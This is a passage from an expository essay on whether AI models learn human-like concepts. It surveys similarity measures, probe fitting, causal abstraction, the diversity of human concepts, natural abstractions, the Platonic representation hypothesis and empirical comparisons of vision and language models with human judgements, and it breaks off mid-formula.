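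Rotating a network's representation doesn't affect any of the four measures, so none of them can show that a particular unit stands for "bird". RSA, CKA and Procrustes are also fairly similar to one another. Lampinen, Chan and colleagues (2025) point out in *Representation biases* that different measures often lead to the same conclusions, and that mathematicians have proved some apparently dissimilar ones to be closely related. Whether to fit a probe probably matters more than which of the other three to use.

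A probe can greatly increase the measured match. Suppose the invented network has a third number that registers feathers very faintly, at 0.1 for the robin and the penguin and 0 for the bat and the aeroplane. This changes no distance by more than 0.01, so the correlation with the person's ratings is still 0.64. But a probe could multiply the third number by 50 and divide the number for flight by three. The robin would then be closer to the penguin than to the bat, and the correlation would rise to 0.96. The probe would be using information about feathers that the network already had, but with a weight learned from the person's judgements.

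### Can a good fit identify the right model?

In *Model-Behavior Alignment under Flexible Evaluation* (2025), Avitan and Golan tested whether the model that scores best after fitting is also the most similar to the system that produced the judgements. Nobody knows which model is most similar to people, so they created artificial participants whose representations they knew.

Avitan and Golan took 20 vision models with different designs and training, and fitted a linear probe for each one to the THINGS judgements. They adjusted each model's temperature so that its answers varied as much as people's do, with a ceiling of 67.8%. They then used one model to generate synthetic odd-one-out judgements. They fitted new probes to this synthetic data for all 20 models, including the one that had generated it, and tested them on images that the probes had not seen. If the method worked, the model that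 had generated the judgements should have predicted them best.

They repeated this 600 times for each of 18 amounts of data, using each of the 20 models as the generator 30 times. Picking a model at random would be right 5% of the time.

| Synthetic judgements used for fitting | How often the true model won |
|---|---|
| thousands | less than 20% |
| about 100,000 | less than 50% |
| 4.2 million | less than 80% |

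A common mistake was to pick a version of OpenAI's CLIP, which learns to match images with captions, when another model had generated the data. For four of the 20 models, an average of more than one rival predicted the model's judgements better than the model itself did. Adding ten more models reduced the success rate to about 70%. Even identifying which of three general types of training the model had received succeeded only 73.7% of the time.

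Avitan and Golan's analysis suggested that models were hard to identify partly because the probe moved their representations so far. Before fitting, the models arranged the objects in clearly different ways. Afterwards their arrangements were much more alike, because each probe had pulled its model towards the same human judgements. Models that had moved a long way were especially hard to identify, as were models whose fitted representations still spread their variation over many dimensions. Longer vectors also give the probe more weights to adjust (a model with 1,024 numbers in its final layer needs a matrix with more than a million), but reducing every model to 500 dimensions did not improve the results.

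The same effect appears in the models' scores on real human judgements. The gap between the best and worst models shrank from 17 percentage points without fitting to nine with the full probe. With the full probe, none of the leading models was significantly better than the others. A researcher who looked only at the fitted scores would see several good models of human concepts and little reason to prefer one.

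Researchers still have reasons to fit models to human data. Predictions get much worse without fitting, and Avitan and Golan argue that even a model that processes images in a human-like way is unlikely to weight every feature exactly as people do. People also differ in how much weight they give to colour or function. Without fitting, a network that represents feathers weakly would score almost the same as one that doesn't represent them at all, although the first would be far easier to correct. One compromise is to let the probe stretch or shrink existing dimensions but not mix them. In the simulations, each increase in flexibility improved prediction but made the models harder to tell apart.

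The relevance of a fitted score also depends on whether engineers build the probe's transformation into the system. If they do, the fitted score describes the system that people will use. If they discard the transformation after the test, the system keeps using its original representation, which the unfitted score describes better.

These success rates apply to one task and one set of models, and Avitan and Golan avoid extending them to brain recordings. Studies of real people are harder in one respect, because the simulations always included the true model among the 20 candidates, whereas no candidate in a real study is a human mind. Avitan and Golan recommend choosing triplets on which the candidate models disagree, which would probably help more than collecting more random judgements.

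### Important features can be hard to see

A similarity score may also miss things that a model has learned. Lampinen, Chan and Hermann (2024), in *Learned feature representations are biased by complexity, learning order, position, and more*, trained small networks to answer two unrelated questions about a list of 32 zeros and ones. The easy question was whether one particular entry was a one, and the hard question was whether four other entries contained an odd number of ones. The networks learned to answer both without mistakes on new lists.

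Lampinen and colleagues then measured how much of the variation in the layer just before the answers was explained by each feature. The easy feature explained over 50% and the hard one about 5%. On a plot of the two main directions of variation, the points formed two clusters, one for each answer to the easy question. Someone looking at the plot would probably conclude that the network had learned only the easy feature. Teaching the hard question first reduced the imbalance but did not remove it.

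This distorts comparisons between systems. In RSA, a network trained on both questions looked very similar to one trained only on the easy question, and very different from one trained only on the hard question. Networks trained only on the hard question did not look much like one another either. One reason is that a network can compute a complicated rule in several ways. For example, it can check that exactly one of two entries is a one by computing "either, but not both", or by computing "the first without the second, or the second without the first". These methods give the same answer but represent the inputs differently.

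Something similar could happen with concepts. A model that reliably distinguished poisonous mushrooms from edible ones might still arrange them almost entirely by colour and shape. Its RSA score would then reflect how well it matched people on colour and shape, even if the people cared mostly about poison. Lampinen and colleagues make a related point about noise ceilings for brain data, which researchers often estimate by predicting one person's brain activity from another's. If two people compute the same difficult feature in different ways, that feature lowers the ceiling as if it were noise, and a model could reach the ceiling without computing it.

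The experiments used networks much simpler than modern AI systems. Lampinen and colleagues found similar imbalances in transformers, the design behind most language models, and in image-processing networks. Some combinations of network, task and training method weakened or reversed the imbalances, so researchers cannot apply one standard correction to every score.

### Testing whether a model uses its structure

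Researchers may also make the opposite mistake, because a probe can find human-like structure that the model does not use. To rule this out, they have to change the representation and check whether the model's behaviour changes as expected.

The invented network, whose rule is that a thing flies if its second number is above 5, also illustrates this. Replacing the robin's second number with the penguin's turns (8, 8) into (8, 2), and the network's answer changes to "doesn't fly". This confirms that the network uses the second number. Replacing the robin's faint number for feathers with the bat's doesn't change the answer, so the network doesn't use that information to answer this question, even though a probe could read off which animals have feathers.

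Causal abstraction is a more systematic version of this test. Researchers first write down a simple causal model of how the system might reason, such as "if it is a bird, it has feathers and lays eggs". They then look for a part of the network that could correspond to "it is a bird". They run the network on two inputs, such as a robin and a trout, and copy that part of the robin's representation into the trout's. Under the causal model, the network should now output that the trout has feathers and lays eggs, but still give the trout's original weight. Researchers repeat the exchange with many pairs and count how often the network's answers match the prediction. A high count is good evidence that the network has a state that works like the concept "bird", because changing it alters several inferences together and leaves unrelated ones alone.

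Causal tests also have limits. Lampinen and colleagues note that researchers usually choose which part to change using the same methods that overlook difficult features, so they can confirm that one part matters and still miss another that matters just as much. A strong intervention can also override other mechanisms that normally contribute, making the chosen part look like the only cause. As an extreme case, they describe homomorphic encryption, a technique for calculating with data without decrypting it. A system that worked this way could reason with a concept that no ordinary probe would find. Existing models are unlikely to work like that, because the technique is too slow for most practical uses, but the example shows that failing to find a concept doesn't prove that a model lacks it.

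### Whose concepts should the model match?

All these measures compare a model with "people", usually by averaging the answers of thousands of participants, but the average may not match what any of them think. If half of a group think a penguin is much more like a chicken than a whale, and half think the opposite, the average answer is that chickens and whales are about equally similar to penguins.

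Marti, Wu and colleagues (2023), in *Latent Diversity in Human Concepts*, tried to count the versions of a concept that people have. They asked 1,799 people in the United States to compare either ten animals or ten politicians. Each participant received one target, such as "finch", and chose which member of each of 36 pairs was more similar to it. Every question came up twice, and people gave the same answer 88% of the time, so they were not answering at random. Marti and colleagues then grouped participants with similar answers, using a statistical method that adds a group only if it explains the answers well enough to justify the extra complexity.

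They found between 5 and 13 groups for each animal and between 9 and 19 for each politician. They estimate that even common nouns have at least ten to thirty versions of their meaning in the wider population. Depending on the animal, two people chosen at random had a 14% to 70% chance of being in the same group. A second experiment, in which 1,000 people answered questions such as "Is a finch smart?", produced similar numbers. Nearly everyone agreed that seals are slippery, but people disagreed about whether seals are graceful. Participants were mostly unaware of these differences and tended to expect about two thirds of others to agree with them, even on questions where almost nobody did.

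Marti and colleagues also report that agreement between two people averages 50% and is as low as 33% for some concepts. These figures are harder to interpret because they can't be simple rates of agreement. When there are only two possible answers, two people chosen at random will agree at least half the time however opinion is divided. A 90–10 split gives 82% agreement. The groups are better evidence, but even they may partly reflect what people paid attention to. Two people may know all the same facts about penguins, but one who thinks about habitat will compare a penguin with a whale, while one who thinks about ancestry will compare it with a chicken.

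Marti and colleagues expect studies of different cultures to find more variation. The comparison of 41 languages described earlier suggests the same for natural kinds, and THINGS contains many animals and foods. Its creators chose the objects to represent American English, and Hebart and colleagues warn that this could bias the results. The question extends beyond words, as Muttenthaler and colleagues also mention research comparing musical expectations across cultures. A high score on THINGS is therefore stronger evidence that a model resembles the people who took part than that it resembles people in general.

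### What would count as success?

To test convincingly whether a model organises animals as adults in the United States do, researchers would first collect judgements from a sample of those adults. They would report how they recruited the participants, how often participants agreed with one another, and how often each participant gave the same answer when asked again. If the participants fell into distinct groups, the researchers would compare the model with each group as well as with the average across all participants.

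Researchers would then test the model on new animals. Setting aside some judgements isn't enough if the same animals appear in the judgements used for fitting, because a probe might learn where those animals belong without learning anything general.

The triplets should also cover several levels of abstraction. "Robin, penguin, hammer" tests whether a model separates animals from tools, "robin, penguin, bat" tests whether it has a category of birds, and "robin, sparrow, wren" tests finer distinctions. *Disentangling objects' contextual associations from perceptual and conceptual attributes* describes the THINGS objects as basic-level concepts, such as dog and car, grouped into 27 broader categories. Three objects drawn at random seldom come from the same category, so an overall score mostly reflects broad distinctions. Researchers should report each level separately, which a newer dataset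 called Levels makes possible.

At each level, researchers would report the unfitted and fitted scores, the noise ceiling and the scores of rival models. They would also run simulations like Avitan and Golan's to check that their method can tell those models apart. A model with a high fitted score and a low unfitted one contains the information needed to predict people's judgements but doesn't organise animals the way people do.

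Finally, they would find the part of the model that seems to represent "bird", swap it between animals, and check that the model's inferences about feathers and eggs change while its inferences about weight do not. They should choose which inferences to test before looking at the representation, so that they include some that matter to people but are barely reflected in the distances between points.

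## Is there reason to expect models to arrive at human concepts unaided?

Models may learn human concepts without any special effort from developers. The world has regularities that any learner could find, such as that feathers tend to come with wings and that unsupported things fall. Finding them helps a learner with limited memory predict the world better, so learners that start out very different might end up with similar concepts. A machine could discover the same clusters of attributes that Rosch and colleagues saw as the basis of human categories.

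### One best way to organise the data?

Kaj Sotala's 2015 essay on concept safety raised the possibility that models might arrive at human concepts unaided. In the comments, Jacob Cannell called this more than a hypothesis. He argued that there is only one optimal solution for a given task, dataset and limit on computation, although it may have many equivalent encodings. Real learners never reach the optimum, but he expected their solutions to become more alike as they approached it.

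Sotala replied that the argument needs two more premises to support any conclusion about people. The same organisation must be best for living cells and for digital computers, and the human brain must have evolved to use something close to it. He thought the first premise was probably false if taken literally, and the second seemed to him to depend on the subject. People combine what they see with what they feel almost exactly as Bayesian statistics prescribes, but evolution has had little time to prepare the brain for abstract mathematics.

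Cannell answered that brains and machines sometimes find the same solution. Cells in the first stage of the visual cortex respond to edges at particular angles, and artificial networks that learn from natural images usually develop similar edge detectors in their first layer. He also thought that most of the cortex is a general-purpose learner that would apply the same methods to mathematics as to vision.

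Even if both premises are true, a task can have several equally good solutions. Suppose someone must sort a red ball, a red brick, a blue ball and a blue brick into two boxes so that the contents of each are easy to describe. Sorting by colour and sorting by shape work equally well, but they group the objects differently, so they are different solutions rather than two encodings of one. Another commenter, torekp, pointed out that the best solution also depends on the criteria, and asked whether anyone knows which criteria shaped the brain. That seems to me the harder problem for the argument, because edge detectors help with almost any visual task, while a concept of a promise helps only a creature that makes agreements.

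### Natural abstractions

The AI alignment researcher John Wentworth has developed a more precise version of the idea, the natural abstraction hypothesis. *Will AGI Learn Alien Concepts?* describes it as the claim that basic features of the world lead almost all cognitive architectures to the same ontologies. Temperature is a good example. A container of gas holds an enormous number of molecules, but someone at one end can predict the gas at the other end from little more than its temperature, which she can measure where she is.

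Wentworth and Lorell (2025), in *Natural Latents*, turn this into a theorem. A latent is a variable that a learner doesn't observe directly but uses to explain what it does observe. Let *X*₁ and *X*₂ be two observed parts of the world and Λ a latent. Λ is natural if it meets two conditions:

Mediation: P(*X*₁, *X*₂ | Λ) = P(*X*₁ | Λ) · P(*X*₂ | Λ)

Redundancy: Λ = *f*₁(*X*₁) = *f*₂(*X*₂) for some functions *f*₁ and *f*₂

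Mediation means that once the latent is known, one part gives no further information about the other. Redundancy means that either part alone is enough to work out the latent. In most interesting cases, both conditions hold approximately.

Suppose Carol flips a coin of unknown bias 1,000 times, and then another 1,000 times. The two batches are the two parts.

| Possible latent | Makes the batches independent? | Recoverable from either batch? |
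|---|---|---|
| the coin's bias | yes | approximately |
| the side that came up more often | no | nearly always |
| every result in the first batch | yes | no |

Only the bias passes both tests. Someone who knows it learns nothing about one batch from the other, and either batch is enough to estimate it to within about 0.03. The more frequent side fails the first test, because someone who knows only that the coin lands mostly heads would still learn from 900 heads in one batch to expect about 900 in the other. The batches have to be large, because a single flip is little evidence of the bias.

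Suppose Alice and Bob make the same predictions about the two batches but explain them with different latents. Wentworth and Lorell prove that if Alice's latent is natural, any latent Bob uses that makes the batches independent will determine hers. They also prove that no other explanatory latent gives Alice this guarantee. Bob could use the complete first batch or the complete second batch as his latent, so Alice's latent must be recoverable from each.

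The theorem allows for small errors. If Carol sees only the second batch, she has on average 0.058 bits of uncertainty about which side came up more often in the first. For comparison, a fair toss has one bit of uncertainty. The theorem then implies that someone who knows the bias has at most about 0.12 bits of uncertainty about which side that was.

The guarantee assumes that the two learners agree on their predictions and on how to divide the world into parts, and that Bob's latents fully explain how the parts are related. It also assumes that a natural latent exists, and one does not always exist. "Determines" is also a weak word here. If Bob memorises the first batch, someone could calculate the bias from his memory, even though Bob has no concept of bias. Wentworth and Lorell still expect systems with limited capacity to represent natural latents, because a natural latent is the smallest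 variable that explains the connection between the parts. They offer this as an intuition, without a proof.

It is also unclear how many everyday concepts are natural latents. A beak or a feathered wing is usually enough to identify a bird, so "bird" roughly meets the redundancy condition. But it fails the mediation condition, because even when you know an animal is a bird, a hawk's beak still predicts a hawk's wing and not a hummingbird's. Any latent that fully explained which beaks go with which wings would still determine whether the animal was a bird. But the theorem gives no reason for a learner to group animals as birds, as Rosch's students did, instead of as hawks.

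### The Platonic representation hypothesis

Huh, Cheung and colleagues (2024) looked for convergence in existing models. In *The Platonic Representation Hypothesis*, they propose that neural networks are converging on a shared statistical model of reality, even when they learn from different kinds of data. A photograph of a dog on a beach and the caption "a dog on a beach" both come from the same scene, so a model that learns from enough photographs and one that learns from enough text should end up representing the same underlying events.

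Their measure finds the *k* items closest to each item in each model, calculates the fraction that appear in both lists, and averages this over all items. With *k* = 1, the invented network with two dimensions and the person who rated the same four things would score 0.5. For both, the robin is the nearest neighbour of the bat and of the aeroplane. But the network puts the robin and the penguin each closest to the bat, while the person puts them closest to each other. Neighbours chosen at random would score a third on average. With *k* = 3 the score would always be 1, because every list would contain all the other items.

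Huh and colleagues compared 78 vision models and found that those that performed better on a range of tasks also represented images in more similar ways. They then gave captions from Wikipedia to language models and the matching pictures to vision models. The better a language model predicted text, the more closely the captions it represented as similar tended to match the pictures the vision models represented as similar.

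Part of Huh and colleagues' explanation resembles Cannell's argument. Fewer representations work well enough for many tasks than for a few, so training on more tasks leaves fewer options, and larger models are more likely to be able to represent the best one. However, more than one option may still remain. Huh and colleagues also recognise that different senses may capture different information, which could prevent complete convergence. For example, touch conveys an object's shape but not its colour.

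### How much agreement survives closer tests

Gröger, Wen and Brbić (2026), in *Revisiting the Platonic Representation Hypothesis*, found that large models can look alike for reasons unrelated to what they have learned. Some similarity scores rise with the number of dimensions. For two unrelated sets of random vectors with as many dimensions as items, the simple version of one such score, centered kernel alignment (CKA), is about 0.5 instead of 0. Researchers also often compare every layer of one model with every layer of another and report the best match, which gives deeper models more chances to get a high score by luck.

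To correct for both effects, Gröger and colleagues shuffled the items in one model many times, recalculated the score each time, and counted only similarity above what shuffling produced. Most of the apparent convergence in measures of overall structure disappeared. The models still matched on which items were neighbours, but not on how far apart those neighbours were. The researchers therefore propose a weaker "Aristotelian" hypothesis, that models converge on shared neighbourhoods.

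In *Back into Plato's Cave*, Koepke, Zverev and colleagues (2026) argue that these neighbourhoods are not very local. Among 1,024 pictures, the ten nearest neighbours of a car may include pictures of anything vaguely like a vehicle, because the set contains nothing closer. They kept the same queries and added more items for the models to choose from.

| Items to choose from | Score with 10 neighbours | Score with 1 neighbour |
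|---|---|---|
| 1,024 | 0.135 | 0.058 |
| 15 million | 0.008 | 0.001 |

With 15 million items, the vision model could find a car in the same pose, while the language model could find a caption about the same make of car. Pairs of vision models and pairs of language models still scored between 0.35 and 0.62 in the larger collections, so the fall in agreement between vision and language models is not just a result of the measure becoming stricter. That agreement remained stable when the number of neighbours grew in proportion to the collection. The two kinds of model agree about broad categories, but much less about which items within a category are most similar.

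On a set of labelled photographs, longer captions improved agreement only up to 100 to 250 words. Agreement didn't consistently fall as the comparisons became finer. On the full ordering of similarities, it reached 51–58% of the level that vision models reached with one another, but on the ordering within each category it reached 77–85%. So the two kinds of model share some fine structure, even though their exact nearest neighbours differ.

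Koepke and colleagues also tested 55 language models, including newer ones. Contrary to the earlier trend, recent models that scored higher on reasoning and knowledge tests did not agree more with vision models. The trend partly continued on two older measures of language ability.

Later work supports a middle position. *What Converges in the Platonic Representation Hypothesis?* (You, Jang and colleagues, 2026) finds that models converge on which items are related, both among close neighbours and across the whole collection, but much less on how far apart the items are. *From Plato to Aristotle* (Shi, Han and colleagues, 2026) arranges the possible kinds of agreement by strength. The original hypothesis is that models reach one of the strongest kinds, but the evidence for it, shared neighbours, is one of the weakest.

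The most striking evidence for convergence comes from experiments that change models' behaviour. In *The Platonic Representation Hypothesis in Jacobian-Space*, Murphy and Brostow (2026) found, for each word, the direction in a model's internal space that most increases its tendency to produce that word. They then fitted a single rotation to map one model's directions onto another's, using some words for fitting and others for testing. Between language models, the rotation had 92% of the steering effect of the best linear map, which can also stretch and shrink dimensions. When they took the direction from "dog" to "elephant" in a model trained only on text and added it to a model processing a photograph of a dog, the second model identified the animal as an elephant.

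The second model had learned from pictures paired with text, which could explain the result, so Murphy and Brostow repeated the test with 19 image classifiers that had never seen text. The rotation still worked on categories it had not been fitted on. But those classifiers had been trained with labels for 1,000 categories that people had chosen, so the experiment can't show that pictures alone would have led the classifiers to the same categories.

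### Agreement with people

Models could also converge with one another and not with people. If every network grouped robins with bats, their groupings would match one another but not a person's. *Convergence Without Understanding* (2026) attributes part of the similarity between language models to their shared architecture and to the statistics of language. It finds that the models converge in how they process inputs but not in how they reason from them, and that the convergence is strongest on hard problems, where their reasoning fails.

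Showing that this convergence extends to people requires separate evidence. *Brain-Language Model Alignment* (2025) predicts that larger and more capable models will match brain activity better if brains also approximate the shared representation. *Seeing Through Words, Speaking Through Pixels* (2025) reports that the distinctions shared by vision and language models correspond to human judgements.

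Ramidi and Scharp (2026), in *The Representational Alignment Hypothesis*, accept that models share a good deal of structure but deny that it must reflect a fundamental level of reality. The models' training data all come from human activity on Earth, which may explain the shared structure. Someone who wants models to have human concepts might welcome this explanation, because human data would then push models towards those concepts even if the world itself didn't. But it also implies that systems that learn mostly from other sources would be less likely to converge on human concepts.

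### Data that fit many concepts

Mathematics also gives reason to doubt that data alone could determine which concepts a learner forms. In 2019, Francesco Locatello and colleagues studied disentangled representations, in which each dimension corresponds to one independent factor, such as an object's size or brightness. They proved that without labels or assumptions about the model or the data, no method is guaranteed to find the right factors.

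For example, suppose size and brightness vary independently in a set of pictures, each following the same bell curve centred on zero. A learner could describe the pictures using those two dimensions, or using (size + brightness)/√2 and (size − brightness)/√2, which are also independent and follow the same bell curve. A model built on either pair could generate exactly the same pictures with the same frequencies, so no number of unlabelled pictures would give the learner a reason to prefer size and brightness over the two mixtures.

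This change is only a rotation, so it wouldn't affect distances or neighbours. Locatello's proof also covers changes that do affect distances. For example, if the pictures form a round cloud of points, we can turn each point about the centre by an angle that depends on how far out it is. The cloud as a whole still looks the same, but points at (1, 0) and (2, 0), which were 1 apart, could end up at (1, 0) and (−2, 0), 3 apart.

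In practice, learners do come with assumptions. Most networks learn smooth functions more easily than ones that swirl their inputs around, and Murphy and Brostow cite proofs that certain training methods recover the underlying factors up to a rotation. Locatello's result therefore doesn't rule out convergence, but it means that convergence must come from what the learners have in common as well as from the data.

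The philosopher Nelson Goodman made a similar point about ordinary words. He defined a thing as "grue" if it is examined before a certain date and is green, or if it is not examined before then and is blue. If that date is still in the future, every green emerald examined so far is also grue. The evidence therefore supports "all emeralds are green" and "all emeralds are grue" equally, but the second implies that emeralds not examined before the date are blue.

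Whether "green" or "grue" is simpler depends on the concepts one starts with. "Grue" seems contrived because its definition mentions a date. Its counterpart, "bleen", covers things examined before that date if they are blue and other things if they are green. Someone who grew up with "grue" and "bleen" would have to mention the date to define "green", which would cover things examined before it if they are grue and other things if they are bleen. Goodman thought people prefer "green" because they have a long record of using it in predictions.

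A network's starting point includes its sensors. A camera records colour but not the date, so an image classifier will learn "green", as a child would, rather than a concept that also depends on the date. This is a good reason to expect agreement about colours and shapes, but a weaker one for concepts such as "well-being", which no sensor measures directly. *The Concept of Representation in ML* (2026) raises what philosophers call the disjunction problem as a related difficulty for the Platonic hypothesis. If an internal state responds to horses and also to cows on a dark night, it might represent horses and sometimes be mistaken, or represent "horse or cow on a dark night" and always be correct. The paper suggests that we may have to look at the task for which a system uses the state to determine which it represents.

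### Concepts made for a purpose

Tasks shape human concepts too. The anthropologist Edwin Hutchins described traditional Pacific navigators who track a voyage by imagining a third island, off to one side, and following its changing position against the stars. Some Western researchers thought the island was an emergency refuge, although it may not exist. The navigators had great difficulty with the bird's-eye view of a modern chart. Both groups wanted to reach the same islands, but they had different tools and formed different concepts.

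Bodies also matter. Koepke and colleagues cite the biologist Jakob von Uexküll's idea that each species lives in its own perceptual world, or *Umwelt*. A tick perceives mostly differences in temperature, and a bat perceives mostly echoes. They also cite James Gibson, who argued that what an animal perceives depends on what it can do.

A defender of natural abstractions can reply that interests determine only which of the available concepts a learner acquires. An alien with no interest in anything on the Earth's surface would have no concept of a tree, but an alien who was interested would probably form the same concept as people, because few things are halfway between a tree and something else. This reply is plausible for trees, but less so for concepts that people invent for a particular activity, which *Will AGI Learn Alien Concepts?* also discusses. Nobody would group certain pieces of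 wood together as pawns without the game of chess. The essay predicts that advanced systems will keep familiar concepts of everyday objects, but diverge from people in theoretical science and in specialised activities of their own.

### What human language settles

Language models learn from text in which people have made many of these choices. Writers use "green" constantly and "grue" almost only when discussing Goodman. They describe chess, promises and well-being from the point of view of creatures with human bodies and interests. A model that predicts their words well must track the distinctions that affect their word choice, including many it would not otherwise need. *Will AGI Learn Alien Concepts?* considers the possibility that learning a language simply means acquiring its ontology.

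This answers much of the worry about which distinctions a model will be able to make, but less of the worry about how it will organise them. Murphy and Brostow cite proofs that training a model to predict the next word or the correct label determines its representations only up to an invertible linear map. Two models could therefore make identical predictions while one stretched a dimension that the other compressed, so that different things would be most similar in each. The rotations suggest that real language models differ less than this theory allows, but the theory does not imply that the organisation they share must be the human one.

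Language also leaves open how a concept applies to new cases. Two models' concepts of well-being might both fit everything people have written about it and still differ when applied to a drug that nobody has invented yet, just as "green" and "grue" fit the same observations until the date in the definition of "grue".

The influence of language could also weaken if later training rewards a system for results in a setting that people have rarely described. To separate the effect of the world from the effect of human data, researchers would need models that learned from observations people had neither selected nor labelled. *Platonic Representation Hypothesis on World Models* (2026) moves towards this by studying models that learn to predict how a visual environment will change. It reports some convergence, though differences in architecture limit it. But DINO-WM, the method it uses, normally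 builds on a vision model already trained on photographs that people chose to take.

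## How human-like are the representations of current models?

Early comparisons between networks and people mostly used image models. In *Human Alignment of Neural Network Representations*, Muttenthaler, Dippel and colleagues (2022) tested a range of vision models on the 1.46 million odd-one-out judgements then available for THINGS, to see whether the models that classify images most accurately also organise them most as people do. A model's accuracy on ImageNet, the standard test of image classification, was almost unrelated to how often it picked the same odd one out as a person, with a correlation of only 0.099.

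To find out what did matter, they compared models that differed in one respect at a time. Networks with the same design but different training objectives (the quantity that training is meant to improve) differed considerably in how well they matched people. Networks with different designs but the same objective matched people about equally well, even though some classified images much better than others. The number of parameters, the adjustable numbers inside a network, made no difference. Among models that learn without labels, the best matches came from contrastive training, which teaches a network to represent two versions of one picture similarly and different pictures differently. Training a network only to represent the versions similarly gave better ImageNet scores but a worse match with people.

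Models also agreed with people more when they were trained on captioned pictures, or on collections much larger and more varied than ImageNet. With a linear probe, these models reached 60% to 61.5% agreement. The noise ceiling for that version of the data was 67.2%, and a model fitted directly to people's choices reached 64%. The caption-trained models scored much the same although their training sets ranged from 400 million to 6.6 billion images, so Muttenthaler and colleagues doubted that more images would close the gap.

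The overall scores hide large differences between concepts. The networks represented food and animals well, but sports equipment and royal objects poorly. The ranking of models also varied by concept. Without a probe, caption-trained models were among the best at recognising what animals have in common, but among the worst with vehicles.

### Size and instruction tuning

More recent studies mostly test language models. In *Uncovering the Computational Ingredients of Human-Like Representations in Large Language Models*, Studdiford, Rogers and colleagues (2025) compared 77 open-weight models with 100 million to 42 billion parameters. They asked each model 35,000 questions about 128 objects from THINGS, in the form "Which item is most similar to a lion: a banjo or a car?" From the answers they built a 30-dimensional map for each model, placing items close together if the model often judged them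 similar. They then used Procrustes alignment to fit each model's map to a map of people's judgements, and measured how much of the variation in the human map it explained.

Studdiford and colleagues analyzed each property of the models separately and then all of them in one regression. Instruction tuning, the further training that teaches a model to follow requests, best predicted a match with human representations.

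| Property of the model | Correlation on its own | Coefficient in the combined regression |
|---|---|---|
| instruction tuning | (tuned models score higher) | 0.13 |
| width of the main representation | 0.54 | 0.048 |
| width of the processing layers (MLPs) | 0.40 | 0.049 |
| length of text it can read at once | 0.35 | 0.042 |
| number of parameters | 0.45 | no significant effect |
| amount of training text | 0.33 | no significant effect |

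Unlike among the vision models, larger models did match people better. Size added no detectable information in the combined regression because the other properties carry much of the same information. In a standard transformer, the number of parameters is roughly proportional to the number of layers times the square of the width, so wide models are nearly always large. The regression therefore doesn't show that size is unimportant.

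Because the 77 models differ in many ways at once, these are only correlations. A few developers publish versions of a model from successive stages of training, which allows a more direct comparison. In the OLMo, Instella and Llama families, the match with people improved after training on example answers and again after training on pairs of better and worse answers. Reinforcement learning on tasks with checkable answers had less effect. Studdiford and colleagues warn that they had too few of these versions for a systematic analysis.

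All these maps come from the models' answers, not their internal activity. Studdiford and colleagues say they used answers because nobody has a general way to find the part of a language model that corresponds to a person's knowledge of meanings, and because asking models and people similar questions treats them alike. But a model's answers also depend on how well it handles the question. A base model, one without instruction tuning, could represent objects exactly as people do, but its map would look badly organised if it often just repeated the first option. Instruction tuning could stop this and raise the score without changing how the model represents objects.

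Some of the improvement may well come from models getting better at following instructions. A model's match with people correlated at 0.68 with its score on a test of following instructions. It correlated slightly more strongly, at 0.71 and 0.74, with scores on two tests of broader knowledge and reasoning, so following instructions is unlikely to be the whole explanation. Instruction tuning also predicted a better match on 213 emotion words, but those results also come from models' answers.

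More capable models do not always match people better. Studdiford and colleagues also tested GPT-5.4, a 2026 model from OpenAI with a reported score of 90.9 on BigBench Hard, a collection of difficult reasoning tasks. Some open models with much lower scores on those tasks matched people better than GPT-5.4 did, although one result for one model is weak evidence about frontier models in general. FastText, a far smaller and older system that gives each word a single fixed vector, also matched people notably well.

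### Category boundaries and typical members

Shani, LeCun and colleagues (2025), in *From Tokens to Thoughts*, examined models' internal vectors rather than their answers. They compared more than 40 language models with three collections of human data from the 1970s, two of them by Eleanor Rosch, which together cover 1,049 items in 34 categories and include ratings of how typical each item is. The researchers put each word into a sentence such as "This is a robin" and recorded the word's vector at every layer of the model. They then sorted the vectors with k-means, an algorithm that divides points into a chosen number of compact groups, and set that number to match the number of human categories.

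Shani and colleagues scored the groups with adjusted mutual information, which is 1 if two groupings are identical and about 0 if they agree only by chance. At a model's best layer, the score was about 0.55. The models therefore recover much of how people divide things into categories such as furniture, birds and clothing, even though the algorithm was not given those categories. The score is slightly inflated, because they chose the best layer by its match with the same human categories.

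They also tested the fixed vectors that a model assigns to words before it considers any context. The main text gives a score of about 0.45 for these vectors, but an appendix table lists 0.16 to 0.27 for BERT-large, an early language model, and below 0.04 for Llama 3.1 70B, which is about 200 times larger. It is therefore unclear how much of the human grouping is present before the model processes the sentence.

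Model size had no consistent effect in English. BERT and similar models, which are trained to fill in missing words, often did as well as far larger models that predict the next word. They kept their advantage when Shani and colleagues compared families of models with matched training data. This resembles the finding that training objectives matter for vision models, but the two kinds of language model also differ in design, so the comparison can't show whether the objective or the design is responsible. Larger models did better in Spanish, German, Italian and Russian, probably because smaller ones had been trained on too little text in those languages.

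The match was much weaker within categories. Shani and colleagues measured how close each item's vector was to its category's vector, such as "robin" to "bird", and correlated this with people's typicality ratings. The table gives the correlations for each of the three collections.

| Model | Rosch, 1973 | Rosch, 1975 | McCloskey and Glucksberg, 1978 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Word2Vec | 0.44 | 0.35 | 0.44 |
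| BERT-large, fixed vectors | 0.38 | 0.28 | 0.25 |
| BERT-large, best layer for categories | −0.12 | 0.15 | 0.03 |
| Llama 3 70B, fixed vectors | 0.15 | 0.16 | 0.16 |
| Llama 3 70B, best layer for categories | −0.11 | 0.02 | 0.05 |

Most of the other language models scored below 0.2. Word2Vec, a method from 2013 that gives each word one fixed vector, did better than any of the large modern models. For both models in the table, the layer that best separated the categories did worse on typicality than the fixed vectors, possibly because grouping all birds together to distinguish them from furniture leaves less room for differences among birds.

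The measure may also explain some of the low correlations. Shani and colleagues' main text describes comparing each item with the name of its category, while their appendix describes comparing it with the centre of a group of items, and the two methods can give different results. The name may be a poor substitute for a prototype, because writers may have more reason to mention that a penguin is a bird than that a robin is, which most readers already know. The text-derived vectors that Zheng and colleagues compared with SPoSE predicted typicality better than any model Shani and colleagues tested, though for different items. The low correlations therefore don't establish that text contains little information about typicality.

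### Do models compress more than people do?

A system that sorts things into categories saves information, because it can remember "bird" and forget which bird. But it also loses detail. *From Tokens to Thoughts* argues that language models compress aggressively, while people keep "inefficient" representations that preserve nuance. The argument depends on a score that Shani and colleagues give to any way of dividing *N* items into groups, where lower is better:

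*L* = complexity + β · distortion

Complexity = log₂ *N* − (1/*N*) Σ *n*ᵢ log₂ *n*ᵢ

Distortion = (1/*N*) Σ *n*ᵢ σᵢ²

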